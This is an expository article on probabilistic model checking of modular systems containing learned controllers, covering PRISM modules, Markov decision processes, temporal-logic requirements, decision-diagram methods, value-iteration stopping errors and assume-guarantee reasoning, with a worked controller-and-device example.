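# Model checking of learned controllers in modular systems

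## Modules, learned controllers and what a model checker computes

Model checking is a family of methods for computing whether a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and expresses the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then examines every behavior the model allows and reports whether the model meets the requirement. Computer scientists developed model checking in the early 1980s, and hardware designers have been its main users.

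Probabilistic model checking extends the method to systems with random events, such as component failures, sensor noise or lost messages. Its result is usually a number, such as the probability of a failure within ten hours of operation. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, reports applications including airbag controllers and cardiac pacemakers.

Some systems that engineers now want to check contain a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The network interacts with sensors, motors, conventional software and a physical environment, and a model of the whole system usually describes these parts as separate modules.

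### Reactive systems and modules

A reactive system, such as a flight controller, keeps responding to its surroundings for as long as it runs, unlike a compiler, which produces its output and stops. To model a reactive system, an engineer picks a set of variables. A state is one assignment of values to all of them, for example "altitude band 3, flaps up, warning light off", and a transition is a step from one state to the next. The verification doesn't cover anything the variables leave out, such as a worn bearing.

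A large system is easier to describe part by part than by listing all its states. A module is a piece of the model with its own variables and rules for updating them. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger 1996; full version 1999) proposed a language for writing such modules. A module controls its private variables, which are invisible from outside, and its interface variables, which other modules can read. Its environment controls its external variables. Time runs in rounds. In each round, the external variables take arbitrary values of the right type, and the module then updates its own variables. No module can stop its environment from acting, and Alur and Henzinger wanted this non-blocking design because it supports reasoning about modules one at a time.

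The input language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, is based on Reactive Modules. A PRISM module consists of variables and commands. Each command has a guard, which is a condition on the variables, and an update, which may be random. The command can run when its guard holds. A module can read the variables of every other module but ordinarily changes only its own.

The parallel composition of several modules is the combined model in which they run side by side, and each of its states combines one state from each module. Action names, written in square brackets in front of the commands, determine which modules move together. If two modules share an action name, they must take that action at the same time, and it cannot happen until both can take it. If only one module has the action, that module moves alone and the others stay in their current states. When several modules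 could each move alone, their steps can interleave in any order.

When modules synchronise on an action, the probabilities of their random updates multiply. In an example from the PRISM manual, two modules share an action that advances one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, so both advance with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Exactly one advances with probability 0.26, and the pair is then deadlocked because every remaining action needs both modules. Reactive Modules rules out such deadlocks by design, while PRISM permits them, issues a warning and makes the deadlocked state repeat forever.

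### A controller and a device

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A controller detects a problem and shuts a device down. It should warn the device first, but with probability 0.2 it omits the warning. A warned device always powers down correctly. An unwarned device fails with probability 0.1. In PRISM's language the two modules look like this:

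```
mdp

module controller
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [detect]   s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2);
  [warn]     s=1 -> (s'=2);
  [shutdown] s=2 -> (s'=3);
  [off]      s=3 -> true;
endmodule

module device
  t : [0..3] init 0;
  [warn]     t=0 -> (t'=1);
  [shutdown] t=0 -> 0.9:(t'=2) + 0.1:(t'=3);
  [shutdown] t=1 -> (t'=2);
  [off]      t=2 -> true;
  [fail]     t=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

The symbol s' stands for the new value of s, and `true` stands for an update that changes nothing. The controller's first command runs when s is 0. With probability 0.8 it leads to state 1, where the warning is due, and with probability 0.2 it leads directly to state 2, where the shutdown is due. The modules synchronise on `warn`, `shutdown` and `off`. Only the controller has `detect`, and only the device has `fail`.

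Each module has four states, which makes sixteen pairs of states, but only six can occur. Working backwards from the end gives the probability of failure from each of those six.

| Combined state (s, t) | What happens next | Probability of eventual failure |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | the device has failed | 1 |
| (3, 2) | the device is safely off | 0 |
| (2, 1) | shutdown after a warning, to (3, 2) | 0 |
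| (1, 0) | warning, to (2, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | shutdown without a warning, to (3, 2) or (3, 3) | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | detection, to (1, 0) or (2, 0) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The combined system starts in (0, 0), so it avoids failure with probability 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

A model checker does the same on a larger scale. It gives every state s an unknown x(s), the probability of eventually reaching a failure from there. It sets x(s) to 1 in the failure states and to 0 in states from which no failure is reachable. For every other state it requires

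x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving there. In a model with loops no last step exists from which to work backwards, so the program solves the equations together, usually by repeated approximation to a chosen precision.

The 0.98 bound applies to the two modules together. The device's description alone does not specify whether a warning or a shutdown comes first, so its probability of failure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Checking the two modules separately is sometimes enough to prove the 0.98 bound, which matters for larger systems because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of modules.

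### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

When the two modules run together, each of the six states has a single possible action, with fixed probabilities for the next state. Such a model is a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, an initial state and, for each state, probabilities of the next state that sum to one.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. Each state offers one or more actions, and the chosen action fixes the probabilities of the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, explains the difference with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The die roll is random, but if it shows a basket, the player chooses which of the remaining fruit to take.

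A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Strategy", "adversary" and "scheduler" also name this mathematical object, but "policy" usually suggests a rule that someone designed or trained, while "scheduler" suggests any way of settling what the model leaves open, including the order in which modules move. A worst-case result holds for every scheduler. To compute a worst-case result, a model checker changes the equation above so that x(s) is the largest sum that any available action gives.

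When a policy makes every choice in an MDP, only chance remains, and the result is called the induced Markov chain. Suppose the controller's designer replaces the random omission with a choice between two actions, "warn" and "skip the warning". The induced chain has failure probability 0 if the policy always warns, 0.1 if it never warns, and the original 0.02 if it skips the warning at random one time in five. Checking the MDP gives the minimum and maximum failure probabilities over all policies, 0 and 0.1, while checking an induced chain gives the failure probability for one controller.

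Some requirements need a policy with memory. The survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes a robot on a grid of six cells that should reach one of its goals within three steps. In one cell, the best move is east if the robot arrives after one step and west if it arrives after two, because only the move west can reach a goal with one step left. A network that receives only the robot's position cannot follow that policy unless the modeller adds the step count to the state. Without a deadline, a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the highest possible probability of reaching a goal.

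Probabilistic automata slightly generalise MDPs. In an MDP, an action name identifies at most one choice in each state, whereas a probabilistic automaton may have several transitions with the same name in one state, each with its own probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, note that standard verification techniques can often treat the two models alike, but that automata are particularly well suited to systems built from several parts. Theorems about splitting a probabilistic system into modules are therefore often about automata, while work on trained policies mostly uses MDPs.

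### Writing down a requirement

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A finite stretch of behaviour, called a bad prefix, is enough to show a violation. For example, if the action `fail` must never occur, nothing that happens after a `fail` can undo the violation. Some requirements that do not sound like safety also qualify, such as "the program terminates within ten time units", which a run violates if it is still going after ten units. A probabilistic safety property adds a bound, for example that under every scheduler, the probability that `fail` never occurs is at least 0.98.

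Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a compact notation for requirements with such bounds. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, illustrates it with a robot that has to reach a goal without colliding. In PRISM's spelling, the formula

`P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]`

means that the robot eventually collides with probability at most 0.01. The letter F stands for "eventually", for which logicians also write a diamond, ◇. The formula

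`P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U "goal" ]`

means that the robot has a chance of 0.99 or more of getting to the goal with no collision before it arrives. The exclamation mark is "not" and U is "until". A robot that never moves could satisfy the collision bound, but it violates the "until" formula, because "until" also requires that the goal is reached at some point.

The model checker returns the probability itself when a question mark replaces the bound. For the controller and the device, the query `Pmax=? [ F t=3 ]` returns the largest probability of failure over all schedulers, which is 0.02. The smallest probability is also 0.02, since there is only one scheduler.

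### Where the network goes

A learned controller can be the decision-maker in such a model. The environment is then an MDP and the network is the policy. In the set-up that Gross describes, the network takes the values of the model's variables, outputs one number for each action, and selects the action with the largest number. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, runs the network in the initial state, adds the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for every new state until none remain. The result is the induced Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to bridge maintenance, describes this chain as a full account of the policy's observable behaviour.

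The model checker needs only the network's output in each reachable state, so it does not have to analyse the network's weights. If the network selects an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The tool therefore verifies the network together with this substitution rule, and the result applies to a deployed controller only if the deployed software handles unavailable actions in the same way.

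A network can also serve as a perception component. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes the usual loop. A sensor produces a reading, such as a camera image, and the perception network estimates the system's state from it. A conventional controller turns the estimate into a command. The physical dynamics turn the command into a new state, which the sensor then measures.

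There are too many possible camera images to list as states of a model, so the analyst replaces the sensor and the network with a simpler probabilistic module that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state. Composing this module with models of the controller and the dynamics yields a Markov chain. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, call building such models an enduring challenge. The analyst can include a learned controller with few inputs in the calculation directly, but usually replaces a perception network with a substitute, and the result is then only as good as the evidence that the substitute resembles the network.

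### Rare failures and long runs

Testing a controller in simulation produces an estimate from sampled runs, which can easily mislead. In the example of the controller and the device, the failure probability is 0.02, so fifty independent trial runs would contain no failure about 36 per cent of the time. If the controller omitted the warning only once in 500 shutdowns, the failure probability would fall to 0.0002, and a thousand trial runs would contain no failure about 82 per cent of the time. Yet a device that goes through ten thousand such shutdowns would still fail at least once with a probability of about 86 per cent. A model checker finds the 0.0002 as readily as the 0.02, because it computes over all the reachable states and does not depend on the rare case appearing in a sample. The practical advantage of simulation is that it works on models far too large to explore completely.

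In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) review methods for verifying policies trained by trial and reward. They point out that such a policy's actions affect which states it encounters later. A small error moves the system to a slightly unusual state, where the next error may be larger, and tests on a fixed set of inputs do not capture this effect.

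The same feedback separates two kinds of verification. A single-decision check, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise, determines whether any input in a given region produces an unacceptable output. Their example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The region contains all sensor readings within a small distance of the nominal one, to allow for noise, and the unacceptable output is "forward". General-purpose neural network verifiers can do this without a model of the environment. In the worst case, the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but the tools for this kind of check are the most mature in the field.

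A closed-loop check covers the network and its environment together over many steps. For the same robot, the requirement is that no run from any permitted starting state reaches a collision. The analyst now also needs a model of how the robot moves, and the computation must track how each decision affects the next.

Neither check can replace the other. A robot that turns left whenever something is ahead and right whenever something is on its left may get stuck in a corner, swinging back and forth forever. Each turn is a sensible response to the reading that triggers it and would pass a single-decision check, but the robot would never reach its goal. Conversely, a network may give a dangerous output for a reading that never arises while the network is in control. That network fails the single-decision check but passes the closed-loop one, and the pass is valid only if the model correctly represents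 which states the system can reach.

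## How combined models grow, and what symbolic methods can and cannot compress

Every module added to a model multiplies the number of combined states, a growth that computer scientists call state explosion. According to lecture slides on PRISM, n parallel modules with m states each can have up to mⁿ combined states. Ten modules of ten states can therefore have up to 10¹⁰, or ten billion. Storing one eight-byte probability per state would take up to 80 gigabytes, and an eleventh module would raise that to 800.

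Each variable added within a module multiplies the number of possible states in the same way. Volk and colleagues first build their orchard game with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, which gives 90 states. The full game, with four kinds of fruit and four pieces of each, has about 22,500 states.

The product of the modules' state counts is only an upper limit on the size of the combined model. The controller and the device reach only six of their sixteen pairs of states, because they must take shared actions together. Modules that rarely synchronise come much closer to the limit.

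### The cost in the worst case

For an MDP written out state by state, the worst-case probability of failure is cheap to compute in theory. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, describe how to turn the problem into a linear program, which has one unknown x(s) per state and one inequality per available action:

minimise Σ x(s), subject to x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every state s and action a,

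with x(s) fixed at 1 in the failure states and never below 0. Algorithms exist that solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size.

A description of ten modules with ten states each fits on a few pages, but the MDP it describes may have ten billion states. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP can therefore take time exponential in the length of the description.

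No known algorithm avoids this for all modular models. For models without probability, deciding whether a set of modules can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. That much memory is enough because a search can guess a run step by step and keep only the current combined state and a step counter. The problem is hard because modules can simulate a computer, with one module for each memory cell. Dexter Kozen proved the corresponding result for finite automata in 1977. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

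If the modules form a Markov chain, with chance but no choice, deciding whether the failure probability exceeds a bound is still PSPACE-complete. With both chance and choice, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, which means exponential time is enough and some inputs need it. Exponential time is enough because a program can write out the whole MDP and solve the linear program. Some inputs need it because a policy that must succeed with certainty has to cope with every random outcome, which makes chance as hard to deal with as an opponent who picks the outcomes. Michael Littman proved the hardness result in 1997 for planning problems with compactly described random actions.

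A compactly written deadline can make model checking as hard as a compactly written model does. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that reaching a goal within a given number of steps is EXPTIME-complete even for an explicit MDP, when the number of steps is written in binary. Thirty binary digits are enough to write a deadline of a billion steps.

These results cover arbitrary modules, including ones designed to simulate a computer. Engineered systems tend to repeat similar parts that interact in few places, and symbolic methods exploit this. Checking the modules one at a time, where a theorem permits it, avoids building the product.

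### Storing sets of states as diagrams

Symbolic model checking describes whole sets of states compactly instead of listing each state. The program encodes each state as bits. The controller's s and the device's t need two bits each, so a combined state takes four. A set of states is a true-or-false function of these four bits that is true only for members of the set. The transition relation, which contains every permitted step, is a function of eight bits, four for the current state and four for the next.

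A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a function as a graph. Each decision node tests one bit and has one outgoing edge for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends in a leaf marked "true" or "false", and all paths test the bits in the same order. The program merges identical parts of the graph and removes any test whose two edges lead to the same node.

The diagram for the set of states in which the device has failed (t = 3) has two decision nodes, one for each bit of t. Adding a hundred modules with four states each would make the set 4¹⁰⁰ times as large, but its diagram would still have two nodes.

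To find all the reachable states, the program begins with the set R₀, which contains only the initial state, and repeatedly computes

Rₖ₊₁(y) = Rₖ(y) ∨ ∃x [ Rₖ(x) ∧ T(x, y) ].

A state y is in the new set if it was in the old set or if the transition relation T contains a step to y from some state x in the old set. The program performs these logical operations directly on the diagrams, without listing the states.

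In the example, R₀ contains (0, 0). The first round adds (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the second adds (2, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The third round adds nothing, so the search ends with six states. The program can easily detect the end because, for a fixed order of the bits, equal sets always have the same diagram. It then intersects the result with the set of bad states. The intersection contains (3, 3), so the device can fail.

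The time and memory required depend on the sizes of the diagrams. Combining two diagrams can give one as large as the product of their sizes, so a long series of operations can still exhaust memory. The sets computed midway through a search sometimes need much larger diagrams than the final set.

### The order of the bits, and functions that no order helps

The order in which a diagram tests the bits can decide whether the method works. Suppose a diagram tests whether two n-bit numbers a and b are equal. If the order alternates between them (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on), the diagram compares one pair of bits at a time. Each pair takes one node for a's bit and two for b's bit, one for each possible value of a's bit. With the two leaves, the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes.

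If all the bits of a come first, the diagram must distinguish all 2ⁿ possible values of a before testing b. The tests on a form a complete tree with 2ⁿ − 1 nodes. The tests on b add 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2 = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 nodes, and the two leaves bring the total to 3·2ⁿ − 1. For ten-bit numbers, this order needs 3,071 nodes, while the other needs 32.

When one module moves alone, the next value of each variable in the other modules must equal its current value, so the transition relation of a modular model contains many equality tests. Symbolic model checkers therefore usually interleave the bits of the current state with those of the next.

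According to *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), deciding whether a given order can be improved is NP-complete, so programs rely on heuristics to find good orders. One common heuristic swaps neighbouring levels of the diagram to look for an order that makes it smaller.

With a good variable order, BDDs can represent very large sets of states compactly. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) describes using them to verify a pipelined circuit. Listing 10²⁰ states at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years, but 67 bits are enough to encode any one of them. The diagrams stayed small because the circuit is regular. A pipeline treats the bits of a word in much the same way and passes data from one stage to the next, so a diagram with a suitable order can repeat a small pattern for each bit. The result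 is not evidence that a model checker can handle an irregular system of that size, or even a much smaller one.

For some functions, such as multiplication, no variable order keeps the diagrams small. Randal Bryant, who developed the modern form of BDDs, proved in 1986 that the diagrams for the product of two n-bit numbers grow exponentially with n, whatever the order of the input bits.

Encoding a neural network as a BDD can lead to a difficulty similar to the one in Bryant's theorem. The theorem does not apply directly, because a trained network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which is easier than multiplying two unknown numbers. The difficulty comes from the sums. To test whether a weighted sum of bits exceeds a threshold, a BDD may have to distinguish the possible partial sums, and with unrelated weights there can be 2ⁱ of them after i bits. Small whole-number weights produce far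 fewer different sums, but the verification result then covers the deployed network only if that network uses the same weights. COOL-MC avoids the problem by using only the network's outputs, but it has to visit the reachable states one by one.

### Probabilities in the leaves

A multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD) has numbers in its leaves, so it can store a probability for every state or every transition. For an MDP with k bits per state and l bits per action, the transition probabilities form one diagram over 2k + l bits.

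*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) extends MTBDDs to unbounded variables and allows formulas in the nodes and leaves. In one example, a program goes through an array of N numbers, tosses a coin for each positive one, and sets a variable x to 0 on heads. A list of every combination of positive and non-positive numbers has 2ᴺ entries. But only the count of positive numbers matters to the expected final value of x, because each one halves that value. The extended diagrams merge the equivalent cases and grow only quadratically with N.

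To compute worst-case probabilities, symbolic tools mostly solve the equations for x(s) by value iteration. The program starts from 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, and repeats one update for every other state:

xᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xᵢ(s′).

With MTBDDs, the sum is a matrix-vector multiplication. The program cuts the matrix into quarters and the vector into halves, multiplies the pieces recursively, and reuses the stored result whenever the same pair of pieces recurs. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, prefer value iteration for symbolic work because it leaves the model's diagram almost unchanged. Other methods modify the model during the computation, which can destroy its regularity and make the diagram grow sharply.

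The estimates often compress badly because two states that differ slightly in their distance from failure usually have different probabilities, and the diagram needs a separate leaf for each value. Klein, Baier and colleagues (2016), in *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, note that the diagram for the estimates can be large even when the model's diagram is small. PRISM's default, the hybrid engine, therefore stores the model as an MTBDD and the estimates in ordinary arrays.

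The arrays again require memory for every state. According to the PRISM manual, the hybrid engine needs two to four of them, each with eight bytes per state. That is 1.6 to 3.2 gigabytes for 10⁸ states, and 160 to 320 gigabytes for the 10¹⁰ states of the ten-module example. PRISM's developers say the hybrid engine normally handles 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC. The engine that uses MTBDDs throughout has handled 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ states in some of their case studies, but its performance is hard to predict.

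MTBDDs can also introduce numerical errors. Computers round most probabilities, so two numbers that should be equal may differ in the last digit, and the program would then fail to merge them. Many implementations therefore treat numbers as equal if they differ by no more than a small threshold δ. Brand, Quist and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Errors in Quantitative System Analysis With Decision Diagrams*, proved that the error after one multiplication of a matrix of probabilities by a vector of probabilities is at most about

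(n + 1)ε + δ · 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where n is the number of bits per state and ε the rounding error of a single operation. For 40 bits, standard 64-bit arithmetic and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the rounding term is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the merging term is 0.0022. That is eleven times the failure probability of 0.0002 in the earlier example of rare omissions. The default comparison precision of PRISM's diagram library is also 10⁻¹⁵. With a threshold of zero the second term disappears, but the diagrams may grow. The formula gives a worst case, and in simulations of quantum circuits Brand and colleagues found that the actual errors varied greatly from one circuit to another.

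### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the right answer but may never reach it, so the program needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when two successive estimates differ by less than a tolerance such as 10⁻⁶. The difference can be small because the estimate is nearly right or because progress is slow.

If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁷ in each step, shuts down safely with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise continues, its probability of eventual failure is 0.5, because failure and safe shutdown are equally likely. Value iteration starts from 0 and computes 10⁻⁷ in the first round. This change is below a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. A rule based on the relative change does better but would still stop at about 0.083.

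Hartmanns and colleagues demonstrate the error with two established model checkers, Storm and mcsta. Their model has a starting state between two chains of n states. One action moves a step along the chain but returns to the start half the time, and another jumps to either end with equal probability. The true lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a particular end are 1/3 and 2/3. For n = 20, standard value iteration in both tools returned 0.247 and 0.500. If that end represented a crash, the reported worst-case probability would be too low. In safety work, such errors usually make a system look safer than it is, because the estimates of the failure probability start too low and rise towards the true value.

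Interval iteration fixes the rule by computing a second sequence of estimates from above, which starts at 1 for every state from which failure is possible and uses the same updates. The true value always lies between the two sequences. As *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains, the program can stop when they are less than 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of the true value. In the slow system above, the upper estimate is still almost 1 after the first round, so the program continues. It needs about 66 million rounds to bring the two estimates within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of each other.

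The upper sequence can get stuck if a policy can circle forever among a group of states. Suppose two states lead to each other and one also has a risky exit. If both upper estimates start at 1, each keeps the other at 1. The program therefore first merges every group of states within which some policy can stay forever.

Later variants reduce the extra work. Sound value iteration derives the upper bound from the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes a method that runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and checks the guess. A wrong guess requires another attempt, and difficult cases may require many. The software can also contain mistakes, and *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses that risk with correctness proofs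 checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Linear programming does not remove the difficulty in practice. On the two-chain model, Hartmanns and colleagues found that the commercial solver Gurobi, with its default settings, gave correct answers only up to n = 18, and the most accurate floating-point solver only up to n = 34. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct results but took longer. After experiments on three benchmark sets, they recommend value iteration, including the optimistic variant, as a sensible default, even though its worst-case running time is exponential and linear programming's is polynomial.

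### Solvers and abstractions

Other symbolic methods use no decision diagrams. Bounded model checking describes a run of k steps as one formula stating that the first state is initial, each state follows from the one before, and a bad state occurs. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then either finds such a run or shows that none exists up to that length. The method is good at finding short failures. If it finds none, a failure could still occur after step k, unless the engineer has another argument that longer runs add nothing new.

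The IC3 algorithm can prove safety without unrolling the model. It maintains a series of sets of states, where the i-th set contains every state reachable within i steps and possibly others. When the solver finds a state in one of these sets that leads to a failure, IC3 tries to show that no step from the preceding set reaches that state. If it succeeds, it excludes the state and as many similar ones as the same reasoning covers. Once two neighbouring sets are equal, no step leads out of that set, and the system is safe because the set contains no failure. PrIC3 (2020) extends the idea to MDPs.

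Solvers can also keep decision diagrams small. The nodes in the diagrams of Basgöze and colleagues contain arithmetic conditions, and some paths combine contradictory conditions, such as a < 1, b < 1 and a + 1 ≤ b for non-negative whole numbers. A solver detects these paths, and the program cuts them. In one example, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. Cutting these paths was essential for proofs by induction, but for the step-by-step computation of probabilities, the solver often took slightly more time than it saved.

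Abstraction makes the model itself smaller by treating groups of states as one. Suppose an engineer merges states that differ only in whether the device has received a warning. A shutdown in the merged state may then fail with probability 0 or 0.1, depending on the original state, and a sound check has to assume 0.1. The check can therefore prove only that the failure probability is at most 0.1, although the true value is 0.02.

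Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates the next step. The program takes the run that violates the requirement in the abstract model and tries to replay it in the detailed one. Here the run contains a warning followed by a failed shutdown, which the detailed model does not allow. The merging was therefore too coarse, so the program separates warned from unwarned devices and checks again. In a non-probabilistic model, a successful replay would have revealed a real error. In a probabilistic model, one run is rarely enough, because violating a bound usually takes many runs whose probabilities add up. Some probabilistic versions therefore turn the abstract model into a game, in which one player makes the choices of the original MDP and the other chooses which of the merged states the system is in.

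### Symbolic and explicit engines compared

An explicit engine stores each state and transition individually. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the most detailed comparison with a symbolic engine. They added MTBDDs to a version of PRISM for turn-based games, which are MDPs where two or more players make the decisions. The table gives times in seconds for four of their largest models that both engines could handle.

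| Model | States | MTBDD nodes | Building: symbolic | Building: explicit | Checking: symbolic | Checking: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in a futures market | 4,058,751 | 12,913 | 0.1 | 48.5 | 16.2 | 255.5 |
| Intruder avoiding an observer | 1,436,404 | 69,407 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 161.2 | 1,558 |
| Robot navigating near a human | 8,732,493 | 67,735 | 2.7 | 10,010 | 62.1 | 323.1 |
| Task scheduling on faulty processors | 9,623,138 | 39,349 | 4.6 | 169.2 | 6,636 | 1,934 |

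The symbolic engine built all four models much faster, although Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that their explicit construction was not highly optimised. The checking times were more mixed. In the intruder model, the symbolic engine's advantage came from the preliminary search for states with probability exactly 0 or 1. It then took 83 seconds to complete value iteration, compared with 14.5 seconds for the explicit engine. In the scheduling model, value iteration took up nearly all of the time, and the symbolic engine was more than three times slower overall.

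Recent comparisons are narrower. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Formal Methods* (2025) reports on non-probabilistic checks with BPpy, a Python library for building systems from separate behaviours that synchronise on events. Its BDD checker used less memory than an explicit one and was fast when there were few events, but its running time rose steeply as the number of events grew. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes a method for proving that a system meets a requirement without revealing the system. Its symbolic scheme handled a network protocol with about two million (2²⁰·⁹) states in under half an hour, while its explicit scheme ran out of time. The symbolic scheme uses no BDDs, and ordinary model checkers routinely handle two million states, so the timeout is due more to the work of preparing the secret proof than to any general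 weakness of explicit engines.

Basgöze and colleagues compared their own symbolic tool with Storm's MTBDD engine, which is also symbolic, on three families of programs. With enough processor threads, their tool was clearly faster on two of the families, and neither tool was clearly faster on the third. They did not test an explicit engine. Hartmanns and colleagues ran a much broader study of algorithms but left out symbolic methods. Neither study therefore shows whether symbolic or explicit engines are better for ordinary MDPs.

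PRISM's *Computation engines* recommends choosing an engine based on the model's structure. The MTBDD engine suits regular models with few different probabilities. The explicit engine suits models that amount to an unstructured list of states, and models with many variables where only a small fraction of the possible combinations can occur. The induced Markov chain of a trained network may well suit the explicit engine, even when the environment's own description is regular. The policy rules out many states that the environment allows, and nothing in training makes the network's choices follow a pattern that a small MTBDD could represent.

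## Theorems on checking non-probabilistic modules separately

The device in the earlier example can fail only if it shuts down without a warning. If we know that the controller always warns first, we can show that the device is safe without looking at the rest of the controller. Assume-guarantee rules turn this kind of argument into a theorem. The models in this section have no probabilities. An unwarned shutdown may or may not lead to a failure, and the requirement is that `fail` never happens. Proving bounds on probabilities requires further conditions.

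### The basic rule

Let M1 and M2 be modules, G the goal for the combined system, and A an assumption about the surroundings of M2. The rule has two premises:

1. M1 always satisfies A.
2. M2 satisfies G in any surroundings that satisfy A.

The conclusion is that M1 and M2 together satisfy G.

For safety properties, A and G can be automata that permit only certain sequences of actions. In *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008), a model checker tests the second premise by running M2 in parallel with A and with a version of G that enters an error state at the first violation. The premise holds exactly when no run reaches the error state.

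To prove the rule, suppose the combined system can violate G. Since G is a safety property, some finite run ends in a violation. Deleting every action in which M1 takes no part from that run leaves a run of M1, which A permits by the first premise. Deleting every action in which M2 takes no part from the original run leaves a run of M2. So M2 and A can follow the original run together as far as the violation, which contradicts the second premise.

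In the example, M1 is a controller that always performs `detect`, `warn` and `shutdown` in that order. (The final `off` doesn't matter here.) M2 is the device, called the "plant" in control engineering. A suitable assumption is that the first action shared with the device is not `shutdown`. As an automaton, the assumption needs two states, one before the first warning and one after. The controller satisfies it because its only shutdown follows a warning. Under the assumption, the device can only go from unwarned to warned and then to safely off, so it never fails.

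The rule saves nothing for modules this small, but two modules with 10,000 states each can have 100 million combined states. With a two-state assumption, each of the two checks covers at most 20,000 states, apart from those needed to track G. If the engineer replaces or retrains the controller without changing its interface, only the first check needs repeating.

Applying the rule repeatedly extends it to more modules, with the assumption from each step becoming the goal of the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues also describe a symmetric rule, in which every module has its own assumption and satisfies G under it. This rule further requires every sequence that violates G to satisfy at least one of the assumptions. The module with that assumption cannot produce the sequence, so the combined system cannot either.

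### Circular rules

The basic rule requires M1 to satisfy A whatever M2 does, but often neither module satisfies its required property on its own. For example, a controller may keep its commands within limits only while the sensor readings are plausible, and the readings may stay plausible only while the commands are within limits. A circular rule lets the engineer check each module on the assumption that the other satisfies its property.

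Alur and Henzinger proved a rule for Reactive Modules that makes it possible to verify two detailed modules without checking them together. Let P1 and P2 be the detailed modules, and Q1 and Q2 simpler modules that describe how they should behave. One module implements another if every sequence of observable values it can produce is also possible for the other. The rule is that if P1 ‖ Q2 implements Q1 and Q1 ‖ P2 implements Q2, then P1 ‖ P2 implements Q1 ‖ Q2, where ‖ is parallel composition.

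For safety properties, it is sound to check each module on the assumption that the other meets its specification, even though this looks circular. Suppose the variables x and y both start at 0. In every round, P1 sets x to the previous value of y, and P2 sets y to the previous value of x. The specification Q1 is "x is always 0" and Q2 is "y is always 0". Each module meets its specification if the other does. Both specifications hold by induction over the rounds, since both variables are 0 at the start, and if they have been 0 so far, each module copies a 0.

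The general proof works the same way. Suppose Q1 ‖ Q2 permits everything that has happened so far, and P1 now updates its variables. Q2 does not control those variables, and a reactive module cannot stop its environment from acting, so Q2 permits the update. The behaviour is therefore possible for P1 ‖ Q2, and by the first premise Q1 permits it too. The argument for an update by P2 is the same with the roles exchanged.

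A module may also wait for another module's new value within the same round, so Alur and Henzinger do the induction over the parts of each round. They rule out cycles of waiting because if x had to equal the new value of y and y had to equal the new value of x, both could change from 0 to 1 at once, and neither specification would fail before the other.

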